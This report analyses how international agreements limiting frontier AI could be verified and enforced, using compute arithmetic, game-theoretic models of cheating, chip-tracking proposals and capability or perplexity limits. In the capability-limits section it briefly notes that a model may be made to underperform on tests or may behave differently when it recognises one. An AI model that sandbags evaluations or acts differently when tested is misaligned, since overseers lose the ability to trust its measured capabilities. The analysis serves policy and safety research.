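# Enforcing international AI agreements: detecting and responding to a party that races ahead

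## What an AI agreement would limit, and where talks stand in December 2026

An international AI agreement is a commitment between states, or between companies, to limit some part of AI development. It might cap the computing power used for any one model, forbid certain kinds of research, or require developers to wait before starting on a stronger system. A party that ignores any of these limits while the others obey it can pull ahead, and if advanced AI turns out to be as powerful as its developers expect, the others may never catch up. Enforcement means preventing, stopping or punishing a breach. As of December 2026, no binding treaty limits frontier AI, meaning the most capable models at a given time. Nobody has therefore had to enforce one, and the subject consists largely of proposals and analogies with nuclear arms control.

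### Chips, training and running

A developer needs four things to build a frontier model: specialised chips, algorithms, data, and people who know how to put them together. In principle an agreement could limit any of them. Algorithms are hard to limit because anyone who learns them can use them, and data is nearly as easy to copy. Inspectors could keep a list of leading researchers, since there are few of them, but could not monitor what they think about. Chips are easier to control because they are expensive physical objects, only a handful of companies can make the best ones, and a large project needs thousands of them, with a power supply and cooling to match. Most proposals for enforcement therefore start from chips. However, as algorithms improve, the same result takes fewer chips, so a fixed cap on computing will become less restrictive each year.

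Developers use chips to train AI models and to run them. A model is a very large set of numbers called parameters. In training, the chips adjust those numbers repeatedly until the model performs well, and the result is a file. Running the model means using that file to answer a question or carry out a task. The amount of computation in both cases is measured in FLOP, where one FLOP is one arithmetic operation, and a chip's speed is measured in FLOP per second. As a rule of thumb, training takes about 6 FLOP per parameter for each token (a word or part of a word) of data, and running takes about 2 FLOP per parameter for each token the model reads or writes.

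Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens of data takes about 6 × 10¹¹ × 10¹³ = 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Running the finished model takes about 2 × 10¹¹ FLOP for each token it reads or writes, so the computing used once for training would be enough to process about 30 trillion tokens.

Analysts compare stocks of different chips by converting them into H100-equivalents. The H100, which Nvidia released in 2022, has a peak speed of roughly 10¹⁵ FLOP per second in the kind of arithmetic common in training. A chip twice as fast counts as two H100s. In practice, chips spend much of their time waiting for data or for one another, so a training run might get 40% of the peak. At that rate, 2,000 H100s would train the model above in about 87 days, and 20 would take nearly 24 years. An inspector who wants to know what a party could build therefore has to ask both how many chips it has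 and how long it can run them. H100-equivalents are a rough measure, because two chips with the same arithmetic speed can differ a lot in memory and in how fast they exchange data with neighbouring chips, which matters when thousands of them work on one model.

Training an AI model is no longer clearly separate from running one. Developers now improve models through reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks and the developer trains it on the results. Much of the computing in that stage goes into running the model. Researchers also increasingly find that their models help them develop better ones faster, as Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace observed in Leicht and Singer (2026), *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?* A data centre that only runs existing models may therefore still be advancing frontier AI, and an agreement that counts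 only training would miss it.

### Finding out and acting on it

Verification means finding out whether a party is keeping the agreement. It is separate from enforcement, and either can fail without the other. A government may have convincing satellite photographs of a secret data centre but no response it is willing to use, or it may have sanctions ready but lack the evidence to persuade its allies to join in.

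Verification also matters before an agreement is signed. In *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, Shih, Song and colleagues (2026) argue that it can give countries more confidence that others are keeping their commitments, and so widen the range of issues on which China and the United States could cooperate. They stress that broad goals have to become concrete claims that someone can check. For example, "develop AI responsibly" would have to become something like "no training run at this site has used more than X FLOP since March". They discuss three complementary approaches, based on oversight, proof and infrastructure, and say that the mechanisms vary in maturity. Scott Singer, Leicht's colleague, calls the science of verification "nascent" and says nobody yet knows quite what is technically possible.

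An inspector under such an agreement has to establish whether the party has declared everything and whether it uses what it declared in the way it stated. People often confuse the two because the word "compliance" covers both. Suppose a member state with a large stock of AI chips leaves 20,000 H100-equivalents out of its declaration. Inspectors visit every declared data centre, count the chips, examine the records and correctly find nothing wrong there, but the state is still in breach. More careful inspection of the declared sites would not reveal the missing chips, so the inspectors need another source of information, such as sales records or satellite images. A state can also declare every chip it owns and then secretly train a forbidden model at a site that inspectors visit every month.

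Before the 1991 Gulf War, the International Atomic Energy Agency regularly inspected the nuclear material that Iraq had declared, while Iraq pursued a weapons programme it had not declared.

### Four ways to race ahead

In secret cheating, the case most people have in mind, a state signs the agreement, declares only some of its chips, and uses the rest for a covert project. The state with 20,000 missing H100-equivalents has at least prepared to do this. Whether it gains from cheating depends on how long the other parties take to find out.

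North Korea openly announced in January 2003 that it was leaving the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and it tested a nuclear weapon in October 2006. When a party leaves openly, there is nothing to detect, and the important quantity is breakout time, which is how long the party needs, from the start of the breach, to reach an advantage that others can no longer undo. A government could spend years building data centres that an AI agreement permits, then withdraw and keep them. The construction would be legal, and the withdrawal might be too if the treaty has an exit clause.

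A state can also never join, as with India, Pakistan and Israel and the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Penalties for breach do not apply to such a state because it has made no promise. Inspectors have no right to enter, and members can use only the pressure or inducements they could use on any other country.

A party could also exploit loopholes. Suppose an agreement forbids any single training run above a certain number of FLOP. A developer could train a model to just under the limit and put the rest of its effort into reinforcement learning, arguing that most of this is running the model, not training it. It could also split one project into several and dispute that they belong together. Inspectors may see all of this and still be unable to call it a violation. Closing the loophole would require rewriting the rule, and the party that benefits from it would have a say in the changes.

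Better detection helps a great deal against a government that cheats in secret, but much less against one that openly withdraws from the agreement or never joined. In those cases, the deciding factor is how large a head start the other parties can tolerate. The same four possibilities exist among companies. Leicht notes that not all of the frontier AI industry supports a slower pace, and that if even one major developer refuses to slow down, almost as much risk remains as before.

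### The record so far

The United States and China have talked about AI on and off since May 2024, when officials first met in Geneva. Later that year, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed in Lima that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, written before the deal of September 2026, treats that as the only concrete understanding on AI between the two governments. The Geneva channel ended with the change of administration in Washington. In May 2026, President Donald Trump visited Beijing and agreed with Xi to start a new dialogue between the governments. Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, found it remarkable that the two leading AI powers had gone more than two years without one.

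Over the weekend of 12 September 2026, the leaders of several AI companies called for a slower pace of frontier development. Nearly 1,400 employees of such companies had also signed a statement asking for the tools that a deliberate slowdown would need. Leicht argued that the industry would then need a standard for what a slower pace means, whether in terms of capabilities, computing power or how companies divide their resources. It would also need a way to judge compliance. Leicht's obvious candidate was a proposal by Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, to place independent evaluators inside companies with access to models, logs and internal communications. Finally, the government would have to want a slowdown, so that it would remove regulatory barriers to coordination, write the standard into law and eventually take it abroad.

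The governments did not want it at the time. China's foreign ministry dismissed Amodei's calls as "fearmongering". Trump indicated he was not interested, and some observers thought he could use antitrust law to stop the companies from coordinating. Singer suspected that China's reaction had more to do with geopolitics than with any settled view, and that it might change as Chinese companies saw evidence of catastrophic risk in their own models. In *The AI arms race has a new front*, a Bloomberg column from early December, Thorbecke (2026) sees some change already, as China's AI industry finds it harder to treat safety as a minor issue.

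Within two weeks of the companies' appeal, though, the two governments had a modest deal. Their officials held a first exchange on AI during trade talks in the United States, according to the Chinese commerce ministry's briefing in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026). Xi then made a state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September. The White House fact sheet on the results announced a dialogue on risks and benefits, with the next meeting by November, and a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents, as Berkowitz reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). Some people compared the channel to the Cold War hotline between Washington and Moscow. Berkowitz noted that nobody had made clear which incidents would justify its use, or what each side would have to tell the other.

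The Chinese version matches in substance. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) lists the dialogue and the channel together as the seventh of eight items. The White House said that the two sides had agreed to refer to AI as "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term, while Xinhua wrote "AI" throughout. Most researchers reserve "superintelligence" for AI that far exceeds human ability, and the following chapters use it that way too. The difference in wording matters little in a statement of goodwill, but in a treaty with limits, disagreement about what the main term covers would be a loophole.

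The September deal sets no limits and offers very little for enforcement. A government could perhaps use the channel to ask about a suspicious building, which would be useful in a crisis, but the channel gives it no right to visit or even to receive an answer.

The next summit took place in Shenzhen on 19 November. Nine days earlier, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told an audience in New York that he hoped the two sides would exchange good practice on testing advanced models before release and on keeping human judgment in command, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Testing methods are the closest thing in the record to a technical basis for verification. Bessent also warned against illusions about the differences between the two countries. Trump had said in September that he was reluctant to add new guardrails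 because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

What the two presidents agreed in Shenzhen depends on whom one asks:

- Bessent said the next day that they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and he ranked this among the major achievements of Trump's trip, as Lawder and Chiacu reported in *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).
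- Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) has Xi saying that the two countries should communicate and coordinate to guard against safety risks and keep AI under human control. It contains no mention of a military agreement, or of a session of the new dialogue.

These accounts are compatible, but they describe different commitments. Xi's sentence covers all AI and reads as a statement of what ought to happen. Bessent's covers military decisions, which is far broader than the Lima statement's nuclear decisions, but it is also weaker, since a human can be "involved" in a decision without controlling it. A week later Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, noted that neither side had explained how the arrangement would work. Even on the most generous reading, it concerns how armed forces use AI, so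 a country could honour it fully while secretly building the most powerful model in the world.

The two sides also left Shenzhen with their disputes over AI chips and export controls unresolved, as Ng reported in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (2026). These disputes matter for any future limit because inspectors would want both countries to declare the same chips that Washington tries to keep from China. A government that has obtained chips despite the controls has a reason to keep quiet about them even if it doesn't intend to cheat on an AI agreement. Trump and Xi may meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami.

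### Two blueprints

Because there is no treaty to examine, work on enforcement relies on texts that describe what one might contain, and two of them are unusually detailed. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that has long warned of the dangers of superintelligence, has drafted an agreement under which a coalition led by the United States and China would stop the race to build it. The draft calls for limits on large training runs, tracking of chips, and restrictions on research that would otherwise erode those limits.

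AI 2040's *Plan A*, from the AI Futures Project, which earlier published the scenario *AI 2027*, describes a deal that the United States and China strike in 2029. AI research becomes public, and companies in several countries advance slowly enough that superintelligence arrives only in 2040. Thomas Larsen and his five co-authors recommend the deal but do not expect it to happen. They do intend their account of its consequences as a prediction of what would follow if it did.

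## Working out when a party gains by cheating

Whether either blueprint could hold depends first on whether a member would do better by breaking it. A rough way to find out is to treat cheating as a bet. Let p be the chance that others catch the cheat in time, G the gain from getting away with it, and P the penalty if they do catch it. Both G and P are relative to what the party would get by complying. A party that cares only about its average outcome cheats if

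(1 − p)G > pP

Adding pG to both sides gives G > p(G + P), so cheating stops paying once p reaches the break-even rate

p* = G / (G + P)

Suppose a party gains 10 if its cheating succeeds and loses 5 if it is caught. Then p* = 10/15, so inspectors need a 67% chance of catching it. If the penalty rises to 40, p* = 10/50, and a 20% chance is enough. Heavy penalties can therefore make up for poor detection, as long as the party believes that others would impose them. If it thinks there is only a 25% chance that they would, a penalty of 40 counts as 10, and p* rises to 50%. The party acts on its own estimates of these numbers, so a government that overrates its ability to hide things may cheat even when inspectors would probably catch it.

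Detection also takes time. Suppose the state that left 20,000 H100-equivalents out of its declaration needs two years to get what it wants from them. *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (Parshall, 2026) also sets two years as a target for discovering a covert training run. If the chance of discovery is the same every month, inspectors need about a 4.5% chance of discovery each month to reach 67% over the two years, and less than 1% a month to reach 20%. If the state needed only six months, inspectors would need about 17% a month to reach 67%.

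### A lead that puts the winner out of reach

The formula works best when a late discovery still leads to a penalty. If a country breaks a trade treaty for ten years, others can still penalise it in the eleventh. But many people expect advanced AI to give whoever controls it a decisive strategic advantage, meaning the ability to dominate everyone else. Nobody would then be able to punish the winner, so detection counts towards p only if it comes early enough before breakout for the others to respond.

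The gain also becomes enormous. With G = 1,000 and P = 40, the break-even rate is 96%. Lowering it back to 20% would take a penalty of 4,000, and it is hard to think of a penalty that large that other governments would be willing to impose.

Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, considers a case with lower stakes. A leading country and a follower six months behind agree to pause, and the only penalty for cheating is the loss of the agreement. Each gets 2.5 if both comply, 3.2 if it secretly advances and isn't caught in time, and 1.0 if it is caught in time and the race resumes. So G is 0.7, P is 1.5, and p* is about 32%.

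A 32% chance of discovery is just enough to make cheating unattractive, and a government that cheated anyway would still succeed 68% of the time. The discovery also has to come within the response window, which for a cheating follower is the time it needs to catch up with the paused leader. In Gan's example, the window is 12 months at the start, but both countries keep adding chips during the pause, so a secret project that starts later can move faster. The window shrinks to 8.6 months after a year and 5.7 months after two, although the visible gap between the countries hasn't changed. By then, keeping the same 32% chance takes about twice as much monitoring as at the start. After month 19, the monitoring would cost each country more than it gains from the agreement.

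A follower with as much computing power as the leader, but six months behind, catches up even sooner, in 4.4 months, and deterring it takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring. If the two are exactly level and any lead is decisive, cheating wins as soon as it starts, and no finite amount of monitoring deters it. Gan chose the payoffs for illustration, so the dates are not forecasts. The model also treats overtaking the paused leader as decisive, even though in the main example the leader restarts on schedule and still reaches the most advanced AI first.

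It is unclear whether a small lead would be decisive. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) suspect that a winner would have to be many steps ahead, and they doubt that any party could get that far while rivals can steal its models. They concede that the argument is not conclusive, since AI that speeds up AI research could open a large gap quickly. If they are right, G is an ordinary large number and penalties still help; otherwise, enforcement depends almost entirely on early detection.

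### Prisoner's dilemma or stag hunt

The calculation so far assumes that everyone else complies, but each party also has to guess what the others will do. Game theorists distinguish two situations that are easy to confuse. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by defecting whatever the other does, even though both would prefer mutual restraint to mutual defection. In a stag hunt, each side does best by cooperating if the other cooperates, and defects only if it expects the other to defect.

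Advocates of racing usually describe AI as a prisoner's dilemma. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum start with that game and change its payoffs step by step until it becomes a stag hunt. They write about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at least as capable as the best humans at every cognitive task. The table gives the payoffs to one of two rival powers.

| Assumption added | Both hold back | It races alone | It holds back alone | Both race | Resulting game |
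|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The case for racing | 3 | 4 | 0 | 2 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| A race is very dangerous | 3 | 4 | 0 | 1 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| Winning may not be decisive | 3 | 3 | 0 | 1 | In between |
| Cooperation and deterrence reduce the risks | 5 | 3 | 0 | 1 | Stag hunt |

In the top row, racing earns 4 instead of 3 if the rival holds back, and 2 instead of 0 if the rival races, so a government would race even if it trusted its rival completely. In the bottom row, the better choice depends on how likely the rival is to hold back. If that chance is q, holding back is worth 5q on average and racing is worth 3q + (1 − q), so holding back is better when q is above one third. The exact threshold means little, because Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum intend only the order of the payoffs to matter.

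The third row supports restraint less than they suggest. They point out that racing no longer dominates, but with these numbers racing never leaves a party worse off than holding back, and it leaves the party better off if the rival races. Their conclusion therefore depends on the last step, where the value of mutual restraint rises from 3 to 5. Someone who doubts that governments could cooperate that well has no reason to accept that increase.

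Enforcement can also turn the game into a stag hunt by making racing alone less attractive. If both sides race after a breach is detected, the payoffs in the top row give G = 4 − 3 = 1 and P = 3 − 2 = 1, so p* is 50%. When the chance of detection is higher than that, a government that expects its rival to comply does best by complying too.

A party would still race if it expected its rival to race. Gan also finds that a race remains a stable outcome if each country expects one, even with enough monitoring to deter cheating. Verification therefore has to reassure honest parties as well as deter dishonest ones, because a government that doesn't want to cheat may still leave an agreement if it wrongly believes that the other side already has.

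### What fear of losing control does to the payoffs

People disagree about which game governments are playing largely because they disagree about how dangerous advanced AI would be to the country that builds it. Leopold Aschenbrenner, whose 2024 essay on the coming decade of AI reportedly influenced policy circles in Washington, wrote that in the race to AGI "the free world's very survival will be at stake". The US government's 2025 AI Action Plan calls winning imperative. The American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, argued that a moratorium by the United States alone would give China an enormous advantage.

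Many advocates of racing accept that AGI might escape human control. However, they expect safety researchers to learn most from the most capable models, so they think a slowdown would hold back safety work as well as delay cures and economic growth. They see loss of control as a technical problem that the winner can solve while racing, and they think it only slightly reduces the value of winning.

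Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply that making AI do what its builders intend would remove only one of several dangers. A rival might start a war to stop the winner, a small group might use obedient AI to seize power, or people might gradually hand over so many decisions to AI that they could not take them back. A race leaves less time to develop laws and treaties against these dangers. They add that much safety research consists of tests meant to show when developers should stop, which are of little use to a developer who would lose too much by stopping.

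Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, assume that a race towards superintelligence carries a 15% risk of catastrophe. If success is worth 10 and catastrophe is a loss of L, a government that races alone and would otherwise succeed can expect 0.85 × 10 − 0.15 × L. With L = 20 this is 5.5, so the government still gains by racing. With L = 100 it is −6.5, so the government would not race even if nobody were watching. Racing stops being worthwhile when L reaches about 57, which means the government must consider catastrophe nearly six times as bad as success is good.

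Roussel and colleagues' model adds the gap between the two states, the size of the winner's advantage, and uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible at all. If both states fear catastrophe enough, both pause. If neither does, both race, which is most likely when they are nearly level. In between, the two may face a stag hunt, or the leader may pause while the state behind takes the opportunity to race. An agreement may therefore need to monitor the weaker party more closely. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports the effect described in its title among human players. This fits the model, although players in a laboratory game are very different from national governments.

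Fear can also weaken enforcement. In Gan's model, the honest country deters cheating by threatening to race again. Under assumptions taken from the AI Futures Project, a race carries an 80% risk of catastrophe and a three-year mutual pause carries 2.3%. The honest country would therefore rather keep waiting than race in response to a breach, so its threat is not credible until about six months of safety research have made a race less deadly. A government that is less afraid than its rivals could exploit this, and *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that some leaders might risk everyone's survival rather than lose. An agreement between frightened governments needs penalties other than restarting the race.

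### Why knowing more about a rival can raise the risk

Governments also act on what they believe about each other's progress. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models this as a race between several teams to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s wins, so taking more precautions lowers a team's chance of winning. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

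A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. At e = 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. Each team picks the safety level that is best for it, given what the others do.

Suppose two teams know each other's capability and the leader is ahead by d. If the leader chooses safety s, the follower can win only by cutting its own safety to just below s − d, and winning that way is worth about s − d to it. Letting the leader win is worth s(1 − e). The follower therefore lets the leader win as long as s is no higher than d/e, and the leader chooses exactly that level, up to a maximum of 1. With full enmity (e = 1) and a lead of 0.3, the leader sets its safety at 0.3 and accepts a 70% chance of disaster because it knows how close the follower is.

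Putting numbers into the formulas for two teams gives the following chances of disaster:

| Setting | No team knows any capability | Each knows only its own | Each knows both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full enmity (e = 1), µ = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Half enmity (e = 0.5), µ = 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

In both rows, the risk is lowest when teams know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own. A team that knows it is weak cuts safety to compensate. With full enmity, knowing the rival's capability as well raises the risk further. With less enmity, this knowledge can lower the risk, because a leader who sees that it is well ahead can be careful without losing its lead. The risk also usually rises with the number of teams.

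This result gives only a limited reason to avoid inspections, which also collect information about rivals. The teams in the model have no agreement to keep, and they learn about each other's capability, not compliance. Under an AI agreement, a report on how good a rival's newest model is could make both sides more reckless if the agreement later collapsed, but a report that a site stayed below its limit reveals little that would matter in a race. Armstrong and colleagues suggest agreements as a way out of the race, and note that secrecy can hinder the trust that agreements require.

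### What inspectors see besides cheating

Inspectors also learn things they were not sent to find out. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that this is the main obstacle to arms control in general. Inspection must be thorough enough to catch cheating, but it must not reveal so much that the inspecting side would gain by attacking or out-arming the state it inspects. If one side needs more inspection to be reassured than the other can safely allow, no deal is possible.

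They also prove that without this trade-off a deal would always be possible, however strong the temptation to cheat. Inspectors could in principle watch everything all the time. A cheat would gain nothing compared with an open arms race, because its rival would know at once and could respond as fast as it would have without a deal. Gan's result for level rivals is different because detection always takes some time in Gan's model, which is more realistic for AI, while Coe and Vaynman allow it to be certain and immediate.

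Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War is their clearest case. Iraq suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors. To check conclusively, inspectors would have had to search Saddam Hussein's palaces and question the security office that had hidden the weapons programmes. That office also protected Saddam, whom the United States was trying to overthrow, and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams. Officials in Washington took the obstruction as proof that Iraq still had something to hide.

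Between the world wars, the great powers limited battleships, which spies could count in the dockyards. They reached no such deal on aircraft or armies, partly because Britain feared that inspectors would discover how few arms it had. In the 1980s, the United States and the Soviet Union got around this problem for intermediate-range missiles by dropping the idea of inspections anywhere at any time. They agreed to more limited visits and a sensor at a missile factory that could recognise a banned missile without revealing the design of permitted ones. Coe and Vaynman picked these cases to test their theory, so the cases are better evidence that the trade-off between verifying compliance and protecting military secrets can block a deal than of how often it does.

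### How far this applies to data centres

In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) identify two properties of a technology that make the trade-off worse. Inspection has to be more intrusive if outsiders cannot easily tell military from civilian uses, and it exposes more if the technology is deeply embedded in a country's armed forces and economy.

Large data centres, like battleships, are easy to detect without an on-site inspection. Parshall estimates that 20,000 H100s in one place would draw about 32 megawatts, and that satellites can readily detect facilities that draw more than about 10. It is much harder to tell what the chips are computing, because the same chips can serve customers and train a forbidden model on the same day. In this respect, data centres are more like the aircraft factories of the 1930s, which could switch quickly from civilian to military production.

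*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) points out that an inspector inside the building might learn which hardware it contains, where that hardware is vulnerable and how the security systems work. All of this would help a saboteur. The models are also in the building, which makes inspection riskier than it is for missiles. An inspector who managed to copy a model's file would give the rival the capability itself, while one who learned a missile's range would give it only information.

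However, private companies own many of the largest data centres, and a site with no role in national defence holds fewer of the secrets that Coe and Vaynman worry about. This advantage will shrink if armed forces run their own systems at the same sites. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) therefore encourages countries to build AI data centres apart from other data centres and from sensitive military sites. This advice is sensible for new data centres but comes too late for existing ones.

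The trade-off between monitoring and secrecy is mild for counting chips but potentially severe for checking what they do, unless technical tools let an operator prove compliance without revealing the AI model. Gan's analysis omits this trade-off and counts only the money and effort that monitoring takes. If it included the harm from exposed secrets, governments would accept less monitoring and the pause would become unsustainable sooner.

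The cheating inequality can take account of this cost. Suppose that full disclosure costs a state D in exposed secrets. Hiding a site now pays if (1 − p)G − pP > −D, and the break-even rate becomes

p* = (G + D) / (G + P)

With G = 10, P = 40 and D = 5, the detection probability needed to deter hiding rises from 20% to 30%. If D is as large as P, even certain detection only makes hiding and complying equally attractive. A state with no intention of racing (G = 0) still gains by hiding chips whenever p is below D/P, which is 12.5% with the same P and D. The 20,000 missing H100-equivalents might be in a military intelligence centre that the government would never show to foreigners, so finding them would not by itself prove a covert project. Halving what an inspection exposes would deter such a state as effectively as doubling the penalty.

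## Setting limits and tracking the chips they apply to

How much a government has to expose depends on what the agreement limits. Inspectors can check a limit on the number of chips by counting hardware, but to check a limit on what a model can do, they have to test the model, which is usually what its owner most wants to protect. There are five main candidates for what to limit.

| Limit on | What an inspector would measure | How a party could get around it |
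|---|---|---|
| Total FLOP of a training run | Chips, their speed and hours of use, or the size of the model and its data | Split one run into several, or shift computing into work that the rule doesn't count |
| Size of a chip cluster | Chips at a site and the links between them | Spread the chips over many small sites |
| Chip production | Chips leaving each factory | Stockpile before the limit starts, or design chips just outside the definition |
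| Measured capability | Scores on a set of tests | Make the model underperform, or hide the best one |
| Perplexity | How well the model predicts text it has not seen | Make its predictions worse without making it less useful |

Training runs, clusters and production all depend on hardware, which inspectors can look for without the owner's help. Tests of capability or perplexity require access to the model, so inspectors can't use them on a model they don't know about. Companies that already let outsiders test their systems could agree on such tests, but governments that suspect each other of running covert projects will also need a limit on hardware.

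### Training thresholds and small clusters

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) presents the MIRI draft, which would limit both training runs and clusters. It would forbid training runs above about 10²⁴ FLOP. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need approval and monitoring, and anyone could carry out smaller runs without approval. Clusters of more than 16 H100-equivalents, or 1,280 GB of accelerator memory, would have to be in monitored facilities. That is the memory of sixteen 80 GB H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025.

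These limits are far below the compute used to train frontier models. The 100-billion-parameter model from the first chapter took 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, six times the upper threshold.

The cluster limit makes the training limit easier to enforce. At 40% of their peak speed, 16 H100s perform about 6.4 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, so they would reach 10²² FLOP in 18 days but would need five years to reach 10²⁴. Someone with a legal, unmonitored cluster could therefore break the lower threshold, probably unnoticed, but could not practically break the upper one. The 20,000 H100-equivalents missing from the member state's declaration would reach the upper threshold in about 35 hours.

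The limit on memory closes a loophole. A manufacturer could design a chip with modest arithmetic speed and a lot of memory. A cluster of such chips would count as only a few H100-equivalents but could hold a very large model.

An inspector can check the FLOP of a declared run by multiplying the number of chips by their speed and the hours they ran, or by applying the rule of 6 FLOP per parameter per token to the developer's records. The two results should roughly agree. Deciding what belongs to the run is harder. A developer could use one model to write training data for another and count only the second model's training. A cheat could also split 20,000 chips among 1,250 sites of 16 each. Each site would be within the limit, although slow connections between sites would make it harder to train one model on all the chips.

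### Why a fixed threshold loses force

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both use 10²⁶ FLOP of training compute to decide which models count as frontier models. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said on 4 December 2026 that most of the Claude models the company released that year were trained with less compute than this, including some that advanced the frontier. McCandlish credited much of the recent progress to better algorithms. Since June, Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP for large developers, although it expects the lower threshold to affect its own models more than most competitors'.

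The forum post *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) called this disclosure really bad news for agreements that rely on verifying computing power. *Plan A*, for example, would publish advances in algorithms on the assumption that inspectors monitor every cluster large enough to exploit them. Vladimir Nesov replied that McCandlish had said "most" models, so Anthropic's strongest ones may well have used more than 10²⁶ FLOP. That makes the news less dramatic but doesn't change the trend.

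The effect compounds quickly. If better methods cut the computing needed for a given result to a third every year, then after t years a limit of T FLOP allows what would have taken 3ᵗ × T at the start. A limit of 10²⁴ would allow the equivalent of 2.7 × 10²⁵ after three years and 10²⁶ after a little over four. To keep the permitted capability constant, the parties would have to lower the limit to about 3.7 × 10²² by the end of the third year. If the computing needed fell to a tenth every year, the original limit would allow the equivalent of 10²⁶ after only two years. The rate is uncertain and probably varies. Epoch AI, a research group, estimates it by comparing the capability of frontier models with the computing used to train them, which separates the effect of better software from that of more chips.

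Lowering the threshold doesn't restore the original situation, because smaller projects also become dangerous. If a project needs 2,000 chips today, at the same rate it will need 74 in three years. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) finds that as the threshold falls, the search for hidden sites is the first enforcement method to fail, because a small site looks like any other building. Tracking new chips still works in principle, since inspectors follow each chip individually, but stealing enough chips is easier when a project needs only a few dozen.

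The MIRI draft restricts research partly to slow this erosion, but Scher and colleagues concede that advances in AI would still make their proposal less effective.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, expects that a developer may be able to stay at the frontier without any training run above 10²⁶ FLOP, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). He still considers computing power perhaps the most important resource in AI research, because developers use so much of it for experiments, synthetic training data and reinforcement learning. If he is right, an agreement should limit a party's total chips or its total computation per year, not only its largest training run.

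### Limits on measured capability

In principle, it would be simpler to limit the capabilities people are worried about. An agreement could forbid models that score above a certain level on tests of hacking, biology or AI research, or on an index such as Epoch AI's that combines many tests into one number. Better algorithms would not weaken such a limit, since a model that exceeds that level would break the rule however little computing power it took.

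But a test becomes less useful for setting limits as models approach its maximum score. When MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on dozens of academic and professional subjects, appeared in 2020, the best model scored 43.9%. GPT-4 later scored 86.4%, and GPT-4.1 reached 90.2% in 2025. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so no model can legitimately score much above 93%, as the newsletter Understanding AI points out. A limit set at 95% would therefore never stop anyone. The parties would have to keep agreeing on new tests, and each negotiation would give the leading country a chance to argue for tests on which its own models do badly.

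An inspector can also test a model only after a developer has trained it, and by then its owner can copy it. A developer could train the model to fail certain questions, or submit a weaker version. The model may also behave differently if it recognises a test. A capability limit is therefore better for deciding when companies must slow down than for catching a state that has decided to cheat.

### The dispute over perplexity

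On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist proposed that developers compare their models by perplexity, a measure that is available earlier, and use it in shared safety standards (Pachocki 2026, *Perplexity and Intelligence*). A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token. If it gave the actual next tokens the probabilities p₁, p₂, ..., pₙ, its loss is the average of −ln p, and its perplexity is e raised to that loss. A model that gives every correct token a probability of 1/4 has a perplexity of 4, as if it were choosing at random among four options. Better models have lower perplexity, so a limit would be a minimum perplexity that developers promise not to go below.

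Developers measure perplexity after pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict an enormous amount of text. Under Pachocki's proposal, they would agree on common limits based on perplexity and other measurements, and would not cross a limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a particular milestone. Perplexity sums up broad ability in a single number and doesn't hit a ceiling as quickly as exam scores do. It also gives a warning before reinforcement learning, when some of the more dangerous abilities may appear.

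OpenAI published the losses of 13 models on a fixed sample of its own code that it had kept out of training. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) calculate that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. Cotra, who works at the evaluation group METR, called perplexity, which is calculated from the loss, a natural measure to track and limit. If the acceleration came from better methods, a cap on training FLOP would have missed much of it.

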